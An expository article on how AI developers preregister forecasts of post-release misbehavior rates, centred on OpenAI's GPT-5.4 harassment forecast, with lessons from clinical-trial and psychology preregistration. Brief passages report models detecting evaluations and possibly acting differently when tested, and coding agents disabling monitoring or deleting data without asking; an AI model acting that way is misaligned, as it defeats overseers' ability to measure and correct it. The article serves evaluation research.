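# Preregistering forecasts of how often an AI model will misbehave after release

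## What a preregistered misbehavior forecast is

A preregistered misbehavior forecast is a developer's numerical estimate of how often a new AI model will misbehave in ordinary use, which the developer enters in a dated public record before looking at how the model behaved. The best-documented example concerns GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. OpenAI's researchers forecast that 36.5 of every 100,000 responses would contain harassment, and later measured a rate of 63.4 in real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report both numbers in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, along with the rate of 56.0 for the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. Because the researchers recorded a number, anyone can calculate that the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.7 and that a guess of no change from the previous model would have been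 closer.

### How developers test a model before release

Before releasing a model, developers run it through evaluations, which are sets of prompts with some way of judging the answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists the company's checks, including targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail. Across the industry, most evaluation prompts are synthetic, handwritten, or chosen from real conversations because they are difficult or adversarial.

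The developer then publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around the model's safety training), health advice, accidental deletion of users' work and gender bias. It also covers how well a monitor can infer misbehavior from the model's written reasoning, and whether the model knows enough biology or hacking to need special safeguards.

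Much of the card consists of scores on hard prompts. OpenAI built its main test of disallowed content around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warned in the card that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary conversations with users. Williams and colleagues set GPT-5.4's failures on those prompts beside the rates they later measured in ChatGPT. Five of the nine categories show the problem:

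| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Rate in ordinary use, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

For harassment, the failure rate on the hard prompts is about 330 times the rate in real use. The ratio varies by category, so a reader can't estimate the other real rates by dividing by 330. On the hard prompts, the failure rate for violence was two and a half times that for sexual content, but in real use sexual content was eight times as common as violence. For extremism, four successive GPT-5 models had a failure rate of zero on the test, while the rate in real use was 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000. These rates are tiny and some of the changes may be chance, but the test didn't detect any of them.

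How often a model misbehaves in use depends on how often users send each kind of prompt, multiplied by how often the model fails on that kind, and summed over all kinds. A hard-prompt test estimates the failure rate for a few kinds that somebody chose. It doesn't measure how often users send them, and it leaves out failures on prompts that nobody thought were hard.

Models can also recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body,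 therefore require in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that scenarios be realistic enough for behavior in them to indicate behavior in similar situations after release.

Hard-prompt tests are still needed to find out what a model does in rare, severe situations, which a sample of ordinary traffic is bad at capturing. OpenAI does not expect its own traffic-based method to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it continues to report hard tests. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from real conversations and from human red-teamers. This comparison does not show how often either model fails in use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also added a clarification that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

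### Rates, graders and incidents

A *misbehavior rate* is the share of a model's responses in real use that a fixed measurement procedure labels as a given kind of misbehavior. Developers usually give it per 100,000 responses because the percentages are awkwardly small.

The procedure uses a *grader*, a second AI model with written instructions for labeling responses. For the GPT-5.4 forecast, the graders ran on an older model, GPT-5 Thinking. Each grader checked only the last response in a conversation for one of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues define harassment as abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or at a group that their separate hate category does not cover. Other categories concern honesty. For example, "lying about tools" covers responses that misstate what a tool returned or invent a result.

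The 63.4 is therefore a count of labels, and its accuracy depends on the grader's. The comparison with the forecast is somewhat more reliable than either number alone, because the same grader produced both. If the grader misses a third of all harassment, it probably misses about a third in both the forecast and the observed figure.

An *incident* is an event in which a model's behavior caused or nearly caused harm. Incidents are much rarer than responses labeled as misbehavior. A hostile reply that the user shrugs off counts toward the misbehavior rate but isn't an incident, because it harms nobody. A false report of finished work counts equally in its own category's rate, and it becomes an incident if someone relies on it and loses something. Williams and colleagues call every labeled response an "incident", which makes their tables sound more alarming than they are.

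### Three conditions that people run together

*Preregistration* means depositing predictions and the plan for analyzing them in a dated public record before the outcomes are known. OpenAI's researchers used the Open Science Framework, an online registry for research plans. They deposited a predicted rate for each category, the start and end dates for measurement, their hypotheses, and the scoring rule and statistical tests they would apply.

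A forecast of this kind can have three properties, and having one does not guarantee the others. If the developer fixes the forecast before releasing the model, it can inform the decision whether to release. If the developer fixes it before seeing the outcomes, the forecast is *outcome-blinded*, which prevents the forecasters from adjusting their numbers toward the answer. If the developer makes it public, the developer cannot quietly drop a bad forecast or pick the best of several.

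These can occur separately, as they did for GPT-5.4. In the system card, dated March 5, 2026, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI made this estimate before release and published it, but without a plan for scoring it. Williams and colleagues submitted their registration on March 6. They describe this as before the release, but a LessWrong post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, puts the release on March 5. Their own schedule agrees with the post, because their measurement window opened seven days after deployment and the conversations they sampled begin on March 12. The one-day difference hardly matters for blinding, since the window had not yet opened, but it does matter for whether the forecast can be called prerelease.

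After the release, the researchers made their simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered revised forecasts, including the 36.5. By then people had been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks and the measurement window had closed, so the 36.5 could not have informed the decision to release the model. The forecast was public and, according to Williams and colleagues, outcome-blinded, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. For two earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers worked out only in retrospect what their method would have predicted. Those figures are useful for testing the method, but they are neither prerelease nor outcome-blinded.

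The kind of evidence also differs for each condition. A registry's timestamp shows when a forecast existed, but outsiders have to take the team's word that nobody had already looked at data on the company's own servers. Publishing an outcome also doesn't make it checkable. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that outside evaluators generally cannot see users' private conversations. This means only OpenAI can recount the published figure of 63.4.

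### Scores, thresholds and promises

A forecast is a claim about events that have not yet happened or been observed, so it can turn out to be wrong, and its errors are informative. A benchmark score describes past results. For example, GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the hard harassment prompts, and nothing users do afterwards can make that figure wrong.

Capability thresholds concern what a model *could* do. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and applied extra safeguards on that basis. The tests behind such a judgment are designed to elicit the most a model can do, and OpenAI treats their results as a lower bound on its capability. Whether a model crosses these thresholds doesn't determine how often it will misbehave in ordinary conversations, for example by lying about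 its tools.

A forecast states how often a developer expects a model to misbehave, whereas a safety promise commits the developer to keeping misbehavior below some level. If OpenAI had promised to keep harassment under 100 per 100,000 responses, it would have kept the promise but learned very little about its ability to predict. Its forecast of 36.5 was wrong, which broke no promise but showed OpenAI that something in its method was off. Treating forecasts as promises distorts them, because a developer that expects to be punished for every overshoot will start forecasting high. Some statements look like forecasts but are too vague to score. In the GPT-5.4 card, for example, OpenAI concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehavior. Almost any outcome is compatible with that statement because OpenAI gave no number for "very significant".

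### Where the idea came from

In April 2024, Alan Chan proposed testing whether developers understand their models by asking them to predict evaluation results. He made the proposal in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, which he wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. He credited an earlier blog post that had briefly described the idea under the name "prediction-based evaluations".

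In his main example, a regulator is deciding whether to license a model. The developer submits the model with its test results. The regulator writes a new, more varied set of tests and describes them in detail, but doesn't let the developer run them. The developer then predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task. If only about half the predictions are right, the developer is doing no better than chance, and its assurances about the model deserve less trust. The regulator might then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve.

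Chan also raised objections to his own scheme. A developer unsure of its tests could run more of them instead of making predictions, and if every developer predicts badly, scoring each one separately adds little. He suggested judging a developer's predictions against those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power was used to train it. A developer that cannot predict better than they do probably does not understand much about its model.

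A misbehavior forecast applies Chan's logic to rates of misbehavior in actual use, so it has to predict both the conditions a model will meet and how it will behave in them. Chan noted that predicting real-world behavior requires both, but he set the question of conditions aside. One of his practical worries was that the developer might secretly run the test. This can't happen before release, because the conversations that will decide the outcome have not happened yet. Outcome-blinding is needed to guard against it after release.

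Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published the method behind the GPT-5.4 numbers in December 2025, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* on OpenAI's alignment research blog. Li and colleagues describe the technique as removing the last assistant response from a real conversation and having a different model write a new one. OpenAI says only, in the GPT-5.4 card, that the earlier research could predict whether true rates would rise very significantly. The study also supplied an early version of the list of dishonest behaviors that the researchers tracked for GPT-5.4.

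Li and colleagues have since found a limit to the technique. After they regenerated the last nine messages of a conversation, the identity of the model that originally wrote it still explained around a tenth of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed to a model. This suggests that a replayed conversation keeps some of the old model's characteristics, though the study did not measure misbehavior rates.

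OpenAI piloted the technique in the GPT-5.4 system card. The March 2026 registration combined it with a public commitment by putting numerical forecasts on a dated record, with a rule for scoring them.

### The task in order

1. Choose which kinds of misbehavior to count and in whose conversations, then freeze the grader for each kind.
2. Produce a number for every kind. OpenAI did this by deployment simulation, replaying recent conversations with the new model writing the next response. The cheapest alternative is to reuse the previous model's rate.
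3. Register the numbers before release, together with the measurement window, the scoring rule and the simpler forecasts they have to beat.
4. Decide whether to release the model, with the forecast as one piece of evidence beside red-teaming and the hard-prompt tests.
5. Wait for the window to close (for GPT-5.4 it ran from day 7 to day 21 after release), then run the same graders on real conversations. Search those conversations as well for misbehavior that no category covers.
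6. Score the forecast against the outcome and against its simpler rivals, and publish the misses with the hits.
7. Use the size and direction of the misses to decide how far to trust the forecast for the next model.

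## Why commit in advance: the evidence from clinical trials and psychology

People who analyze data have to make many choices that the question doesn't settle, such as which cases to leave out or which outcome to treat as the main one. If they can see how each choice changes the answer, they tend to make the choices that give the answer they wanted, often without noticing. Committing to the choices before anyone knows the results removes that opportunity. A developer that counts its own model's misbehavior has many such choices to make and prefers some answers to others, so it should commit in advance too.

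That is the main argument for registering a forecast. Medicine and psychology have tried the same remedy on thousands of studies, with mixed results.

### How free choices lead to welcome results

Suppose researchers test a drug that does nothing on ten unrelated outcomes. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if one at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the drug has no effect. The chance that at least one of the ten outcomes will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researchers then write up that outcome as the one they cared about all along, readers will think the chance of a false positive was 5%. Psychologists call this p-hacking, and researchers can do it without meaning to mislead anyone, because each choice along the way can seem reasonable.

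To see how much room there is for such choices, researchers have given many teams the same data to analyze. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) summarizes three of these experiments. In one, 29 teams with a soccer dataset disagreed about the size of an effect and whether it was significant. In another, 73 teams testing a hypothesis about social policy disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. In the third, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about markets, and their answers varied by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within any one team's analysis.

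These experiments show that analysts have room to make different choices, but not that they use it to get the answers they like. This is easier to test with AI agents, because an experimenter can assign them beliefs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents the same data and question but opposing prior beliefs, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents tried different kinds of analysis and often reached opposite conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), changing an agent's persona or language model shifted the results even among analyses that an AI judge had approved. Checking a finished analysis for mistakes would therefore not remove this kind of bias. A company's staff aren't given a persona and told what to believe, so their bias could be much weaker than the agents'.

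### The choices open to a developer

Experiments on AI models give researchers even more choices than experiments on people, and they cost very little to repeat. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists these choices, including the model version, the wording of the prompt, the randomness setting, and what to do when a model refuses to answer. To show how much they matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions, and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment.

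On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 versions ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have reported a few reasonable-looking versions to show that models anchor as people do, or a different few to show that they don't anchor at all, and readers would not have known about the rest. Some of the spread must reflect real differences between the nine models, so it overstates how much the result depends on arbitrary choices.

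A developer measuring misbehavior has to make similar choices. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had to choose the grader, the categories and the conversations to count. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, traffic from OpenAI's API and coding agent, and any conversation with an attached file. They had reasons for these exclusions, such as privacy and technical limits, but each one could raise or lower the measured rate.

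The time window may matter most. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehavior rates varied during a single model's deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger. A developer that could pick its window afterwards could therefore often decide whether the new model looked better or worse than the old one. (For the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger, and some of the variation within a deployment came from OpenAI adjusting its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model.)

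Developers have a stake in the results, because a low rate makes a release look safe, and researchers who have invented a forecasting method would like it to work. The GPT-5.4 study contains a small example of an error that favored the researchers' method. They were testing whether deployment simulation forecast better than the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Their registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses, but the correct figure was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the error made the baseline look off by a factor of 4.4 when it was off by a factor of 1.2.

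With the wrong figure of 74, deployment simulation had a better average score than the baseline across the 20 categories. Correcting the figure reversed that order, though the difference was not statistically significant in either case. The researchers found the error themselves and reported that it had favored their method, but they found it only after seeing the outcomes, when they could have been tempted to leave it alone. Because the original figure is still on the public record, anyone can see what changed and in which direction.

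A registration can fix only the choices its authors think of. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes how Bertran and colleagues used a fixed checklist to sort AI analysts' decisions. About a third of the 1,120 items didn't fit anywhere on the checklist, and in one example a decision missing from it changed the conclusion.

Besides guarding against bias, a record of forecasts shows whether the tests that developers run before release predict anything. Williams and colleagues looked back at three successive releases to see whether OpenAI's hard-prompt tests had correctly indicated whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests got the direction right in 7 of 13 cases. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, for which the test score stayed at zero and so gave no prediction. Deployment simulation was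 right in 12 of the 13 cases, though for two of the three releases the researchers worked out its predictions only in retrospect.

### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine has long experience with advance commitments. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public trial registry, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring trials to be registered in advance to be considered for publication, and thousands of journals now claim to follow that policy, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act required sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them and post the results.

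*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

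Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused some or all of the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found some alternatives unlikely. For example, the later trials used a placebo for comparison about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so tougher comparison treatments are unlikely to explain the drop. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that their data can't show causation.

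Eighteen of the 25 later trials in the study's table received their first funding before the registry opened, so many of the investigators probably registered after their trial was under way. Registering late can still fix the main outcome before anyone sees the results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering at the start. The study also divides the trials at 2000, so it doesn't test the 2005 or 2007 rules.

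The better evidence for registration comes from within the later group. Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the registered main outcome. If the investigators could have chosen their main outcome at the end, they could have picked one of those measures, and the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

Registration does little good unless somebody compares the published paper with the registered plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and to declare any changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that broke the standard, even though the team counted a changed outcome as correctly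 reported if the authors declared the change. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new.

Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one, and *The Lancet* published most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors didn't accept the standard their own journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal* told the team that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report.

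Changes to the main outcome are common in other samples too. The 2023 review pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies differ from their registration or protocol on a main outcome. Many of the articles didn't record whether the change was disclosed, so the share of undisclosed changes is lower by some unknown amount. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found changes in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals. Giving peer reviewers the registration doesn't seem to fix this, since a trial mentioned in the 2023 review tested it and found no effect.

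Not all of these changes are attempts to improve the result. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined how switching affected significance, and the switch favored significant results in about half of the trials.

Late registration and missing results weaken the commitment further. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) checked 559 published trials. Four had no registration, 92 had registered only after the study was complete, and 74 had registered without a clear main outcome. Of the remaining 389, 130 had changed a main outcome by the time of publication. That leaves 259 trials, or 46%, that registered a clear main outcome in time and kept it. When results are never published, a registry at least lets outsiders notice that they are missing. Kaplan and Irvin searched for the main papers of 84 large trials and found that 10 had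 never appeared, even though large trials are the most likely to be published.

### What preregistration did for psychology

Psychologists took up preregistration after finding that many of their results could not be replicated. Vaccaro recounts that in 2015 researchers repeated a large set of published studies and got significant results in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. In a larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), replications succeeded for 151 of 274 claims. P-hacking and journals' preference for positive results are two possible reasons for such failures.

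Some journals now offer Registered Reports, a format in which they decide whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

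This gap is large, but committing in advance may not explain all of it. A Registered Report also guarantees publication, so results get published even when the hypothesis fails, and reviewers can improve the plan before the study starts. Researchers also choose when to use the format, and may do so for ideas they are less sure of.

A closer comparison gives a much less impressive result. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies were just as likely to report significant results, and their effects were not reliably smaller. Their samples were larger, averaging about 960 participants against 537. This comparison is also confounded, because researchers decide whether to preregister. Vaccaro cites a published version of it as evidence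 that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but the researchers found no significant difference in either.

One explanation is that psychologists often don't follow their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined early papers that had earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science*. They dropped 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked basic details such as the sample size. Of the remaining 27 studies, two had followed their plan exactly and one had disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the researchers hadn't fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

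Some departures from a preregistered plan are trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. Changing a plan can also be the right thing to do if researchers explain the change. It is unclear how much undisclosed departures distort results. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting papers. About half of the studies had dropped a planned hypothesis and 57% had added one. If researchers were adding hypotheses to have something positive to report, the added ones should be significant more often than the others, but there was not enough evidence that they were. Carelessness may explain many of these departures. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), a study of 300 preregistrations by van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, found that plans often lacked methodological detail,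 which is consistent with carelessness. It also found that more comprehensive templates typically produced plans that other researchers could carry out.

In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues, who included some of the leading advocates of preregistration. The paper had reported that rigorous methods, including preregistration, could make new findings highly replicable. Its replication rate for 16 findings was 86%, according to the news report *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. One of the researchers was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which runs the registry that OpenAI later used.

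The paper claimed that its analyses were preregistered, but the analyses behind its main claim were not. Bak-Coleman and Devezer showed in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project originally set out to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists study them. It found no support for that idea, and most of those results appeared in the paper's supplement. The editors' reasons for the retraction included "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

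So the authors, the reviewers and the journal all missed that the claim of preregistration was false. The registration was still useful, because critics could compare the paper with the original plan. Getting the paper retracted then took an investigation of more than seven months.

### Can a commitment make up for a weak theory?

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that researchers have so much freedom in their analyses because their theories are too vague to predict what should happen. Writing down a vague prediction in advance doesn't make it more precise, and a good theory would constrain the analysis even without preregistration.

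Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, reached a similar view after reviewing the Protzko paper for the journal's investigation. She doesn't object to researchers preregistering if they find it helpful, but she warns them not to expect it to turn their results into solid science. The first commenter on her post relays the usual reply, that preregistration is a tool for a specific problem and nobody should expect it to fix science alone. The commenter adds that it may help indirectly, because researchers have less reason to run sloppy studies if those studies no longer produce impressive results.

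The reply seems right but incomplete, and the objection is weaker against numerical forecasts than against most psychology. A psychologist who predicts that one group will score higher than another will often be right by luck. A forecast like OpenAI's 36.5 for harassment is much less likely to come true by luck, because almost every possible outcome would have differed from it.

But the objection still applies to what the developer counts. A developer could accurately forecast how often its model does something that hardly matters, or use a category so badly defined that nobody knows what the rate means. It could also forecast well by copying the last model's rate, without understanding anything about the new one. Registration doesn't fix these problems, but it makes them easier to see.

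### How far the comparison with trials holds

Clinical trial investigators usually register a test of whether a treatment works, and those who p-hack are trying to get the result past a significance threshold. A misbehavior forecast is an estimate with no threshold to pass, but Vaccaro points out that people can also choose how to measure success after seeing the results. She recommends registering the quantity to be estimated and the scoring rule.

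For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat the previous-rate baseline in 11 of 20 categories but not on the average score. If Williams and colleagues had been free to choose between these measures afterwards, they could have reported a modest success. Because they had registered the average score as their test, they had to report that the result did not support their main hypothesis.

Vaccaro argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can quietly run hundreds of versions of an experiment and report one. She is responding to Horton and colleagues, who argue that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She wants researchers to disclose how many versions they tried beforehand. For a forecast, trying many versions beforehand is mostly harmless. A developer that tests fifty simulation methods on old models and registers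 the best one still doesn't know how the new model will behave in real use. The danger comes later, when the developer has the real conversations and can easily rerun the count with a different grader or filter, and preventing this is the most important thing a registration needs to do.

Developers also have more control over the outcome than drug companies do. A drug company can't easily change a pill mid-trial without spoiling the trial, but a developer can change a released model's system prompt at any time, and should do so if the model is misbehaving. A forecast may then be wrong because the developer fixed a problem, or right because the developer nudged the misbehavior rate toward the predicted value. Registration can't prevent that kind of nudging, which is one of several ways to distort forecasts.

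AI misbehavior is also more open to interpretation than the outcomes of some clinical trials. Several of the heart trials used death from any cause as their main outcome, whereas whether a reply counts as harassment depends on a grader that the developer chose and wrote the instructions for. Freezing the grader keeps the developer from adjusting it later, but doesn't correct a grader that was too lenient from the start.

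The biggest difference is who can check the result. Goldacre and colleagues took between one and seven hours to check each trial, using published papers, protocols and registry entries. An outsider could similarly compare OpenAI's March and April registrations with the final paper to see whether the researchers had kept the categories, window and scoring rule they registered. But an outsider could not check whether they had counted correctly, since only OpenAI has the conversations.

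## Deciding what to count

Before a developer can forecast a misbehavior rate, it has to decide what counts as misbehavior and what to divide the count by. These choices can change the rate much more than switching models does, so a reader who doesn't know them can't tell what a figure like 36.5 per 100,000 means.

### Categories and severity

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used 20 categories. Eleven cover content or conduct toward users that OpenAI doesn't allow: harassment, hate, extremism, graphic violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, unsafe help with self-harm, help with violent crime, help with non-violent crime, reinforcing delusions, and encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the model. The other nine mostly concern honesty. They include claiming to work in the background, to have finished a task, and to have first-hand experience of the physical world.

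Some definitions are narrower than their names suggest. A response counts as "fabricated facts" only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the information isn't true. Honest mistakes don't count, so GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3 per 100,000 is not its rate of factual errors.

A developer needs a separate forecast for each category, because a single overall rate can hide changes in the rare ones. Four of the honesty categories account for about 72% of all the labels for GPT-5.4, while sexual content involving minors accounts for less than 1%. The rate of that last category could double and the total would barely change.

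The 20 categories also have no levels of severity, so an insult and a threat each count as one case of harassment. OpenAI rates the behavior of its coding agents by severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Levels 1 and 2 cover behavior such as overstating confidence. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reserves level 3 for actions that would probably surprise a reasonable user and draw a strong objection, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 is for behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

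OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behavior on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor, which serves as the grader, flagged 13.62% of them at level 1 or 2 and 0.063% at level 3 or above. OpenAI could have reported misbehavior in about one task in seven if it counted everything from level 1 up, or about one in 1,600 if it counted only level 3 and above.

Graders don't apply such a cutoff perfectly. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher to 97.6% of real transcripts that staff had labeled level 3, but to only 69% of those they considered borderline. A forecast for level 3 alone is therefore sensitive to small changes in the grader.

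Changing the list of categories can also make two rates impossible to compare. OpenAI put the level-3 rate at 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and at 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol in September. In between, it expanded the list for coding agents from 6 categories to 11 and used different tasks. Nobody can tell from the published numbers how much of the increase came from the model.

### Responses, conversations, tasks and users

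Williams and colleagues count *assistant turns*, which are single responses from the model. Counting conversations or users instead would have given higher percentages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates by message and by user. Signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of users active in a given week. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users. These figures describe users' distress rather than the model's misbehavior, but the choice of unit has the same effect on both.

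The user figures are higher because a user who sent many messages is counted if even one of them qualifies. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its responses, and the responses are independent, a user who receives *n* responses has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one case. At GPT-5.4's harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000, someone who receives 50 responses in a week would have about a 3% chance of seeing harassment.

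In practice, responses aren't independent. A few people who keep asking for abusive content may account for much of it, in which case far fewer than 3% of users would see any. A developer can't reliably convert the rate per response into the number of people affected, so to forecast that number it has to count people.

Counting responses is better for comparing models, since the rate doesn't rise merely because people chat more. But it works less well for some categories, such as reinforcing a delusion, which may take many exchanges, each only slightly wrong. The graders for GPT-5.4 labeled only the last response, so they could miss a pattern that is obvious across the whole conversation.

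The problem is larger with agents. GPT-6 Astra's 0.063% is 63 per 100,000 tasks, which almost exactly matches GPT-5.4's harassment rate per 100,000 responses, but the two numbers have very little in common. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls (commands to search, edit files or run programs), and each is an opportunity to do something the user didn't authorize.

### Which traffic, which system and which weeks

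Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, staff and business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. They describe their rates as most representative of the conversations that remain.

Some of these exclusions remove whole kinds of failure. A sample with no attachments, for example, can't include cases where a model misreports the contents of an attached spreadsheet. Other exclusions may change how common a failure looks. People might use temporary chats for subjects they don't want in their history, which could make sexual content more common there. Williams and colleagues don't report rates for the excluded traffic.

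A forecast can be accurate despite such gaps, because the developer applies the same exclusions to the forecast and to the outcome. A good score on ordinary ChatGPT conversations is therefore no evidence about business customers or coding agents, each of which needs a separate forecast. OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks is a step toward a forecast for coding agents, but the company warns that staff traffic differs from customer traffic and treats the results mainly as a signal about internal risk.

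The developer must also decide whether to forecast the behavior of the model alone or with its safeguards, such as filters that block harmful responses. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI gave rates for the model alone and said it expected lower rates in production. It later estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would potentially violate the harassment policy, again without accounting for the safeguards.

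A developer can reasonably count either what the model writes or what users see, but the forecast and the outcome have to use the same count. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that its model will write 60 hateful responses per 100,000, and a filter stops half of them. If the developer counts only the responses that users saw, it will find 30 and conclude that the forecast was too high by a factor of two.

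Standing instructions to the model raise the same issue. OpenAI ran deliberately difficult workplace tests with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. With it, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. The older model's rate was more than five times the newer model's without the policy, but less than three times with it.

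The last choice is the time window. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used conversations from March 12 to March 26, 2026. Starting a week after release leaves out some of the first days, when many people may be trying the model out of curiosity. A longer window would give more data, but delay the result and give OpenAI more time to change the system prompt.

Their data for the previous model, GPT-5.2, ran from December 11 to January 31, a period that includes the winter holidays. Students and office workers probably use ChatGPT differently during the holidays, so some of the difference between the two models' rates could come from the time of year.

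### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a kind of misbehavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses. A grader catches all 10, but it also wrongly flags 0.01% of the 99,990 harmless responses, or about 10. The measured rate is then about 20 per 100,000, double the true rate, and about half of the flagged responses are harmless.

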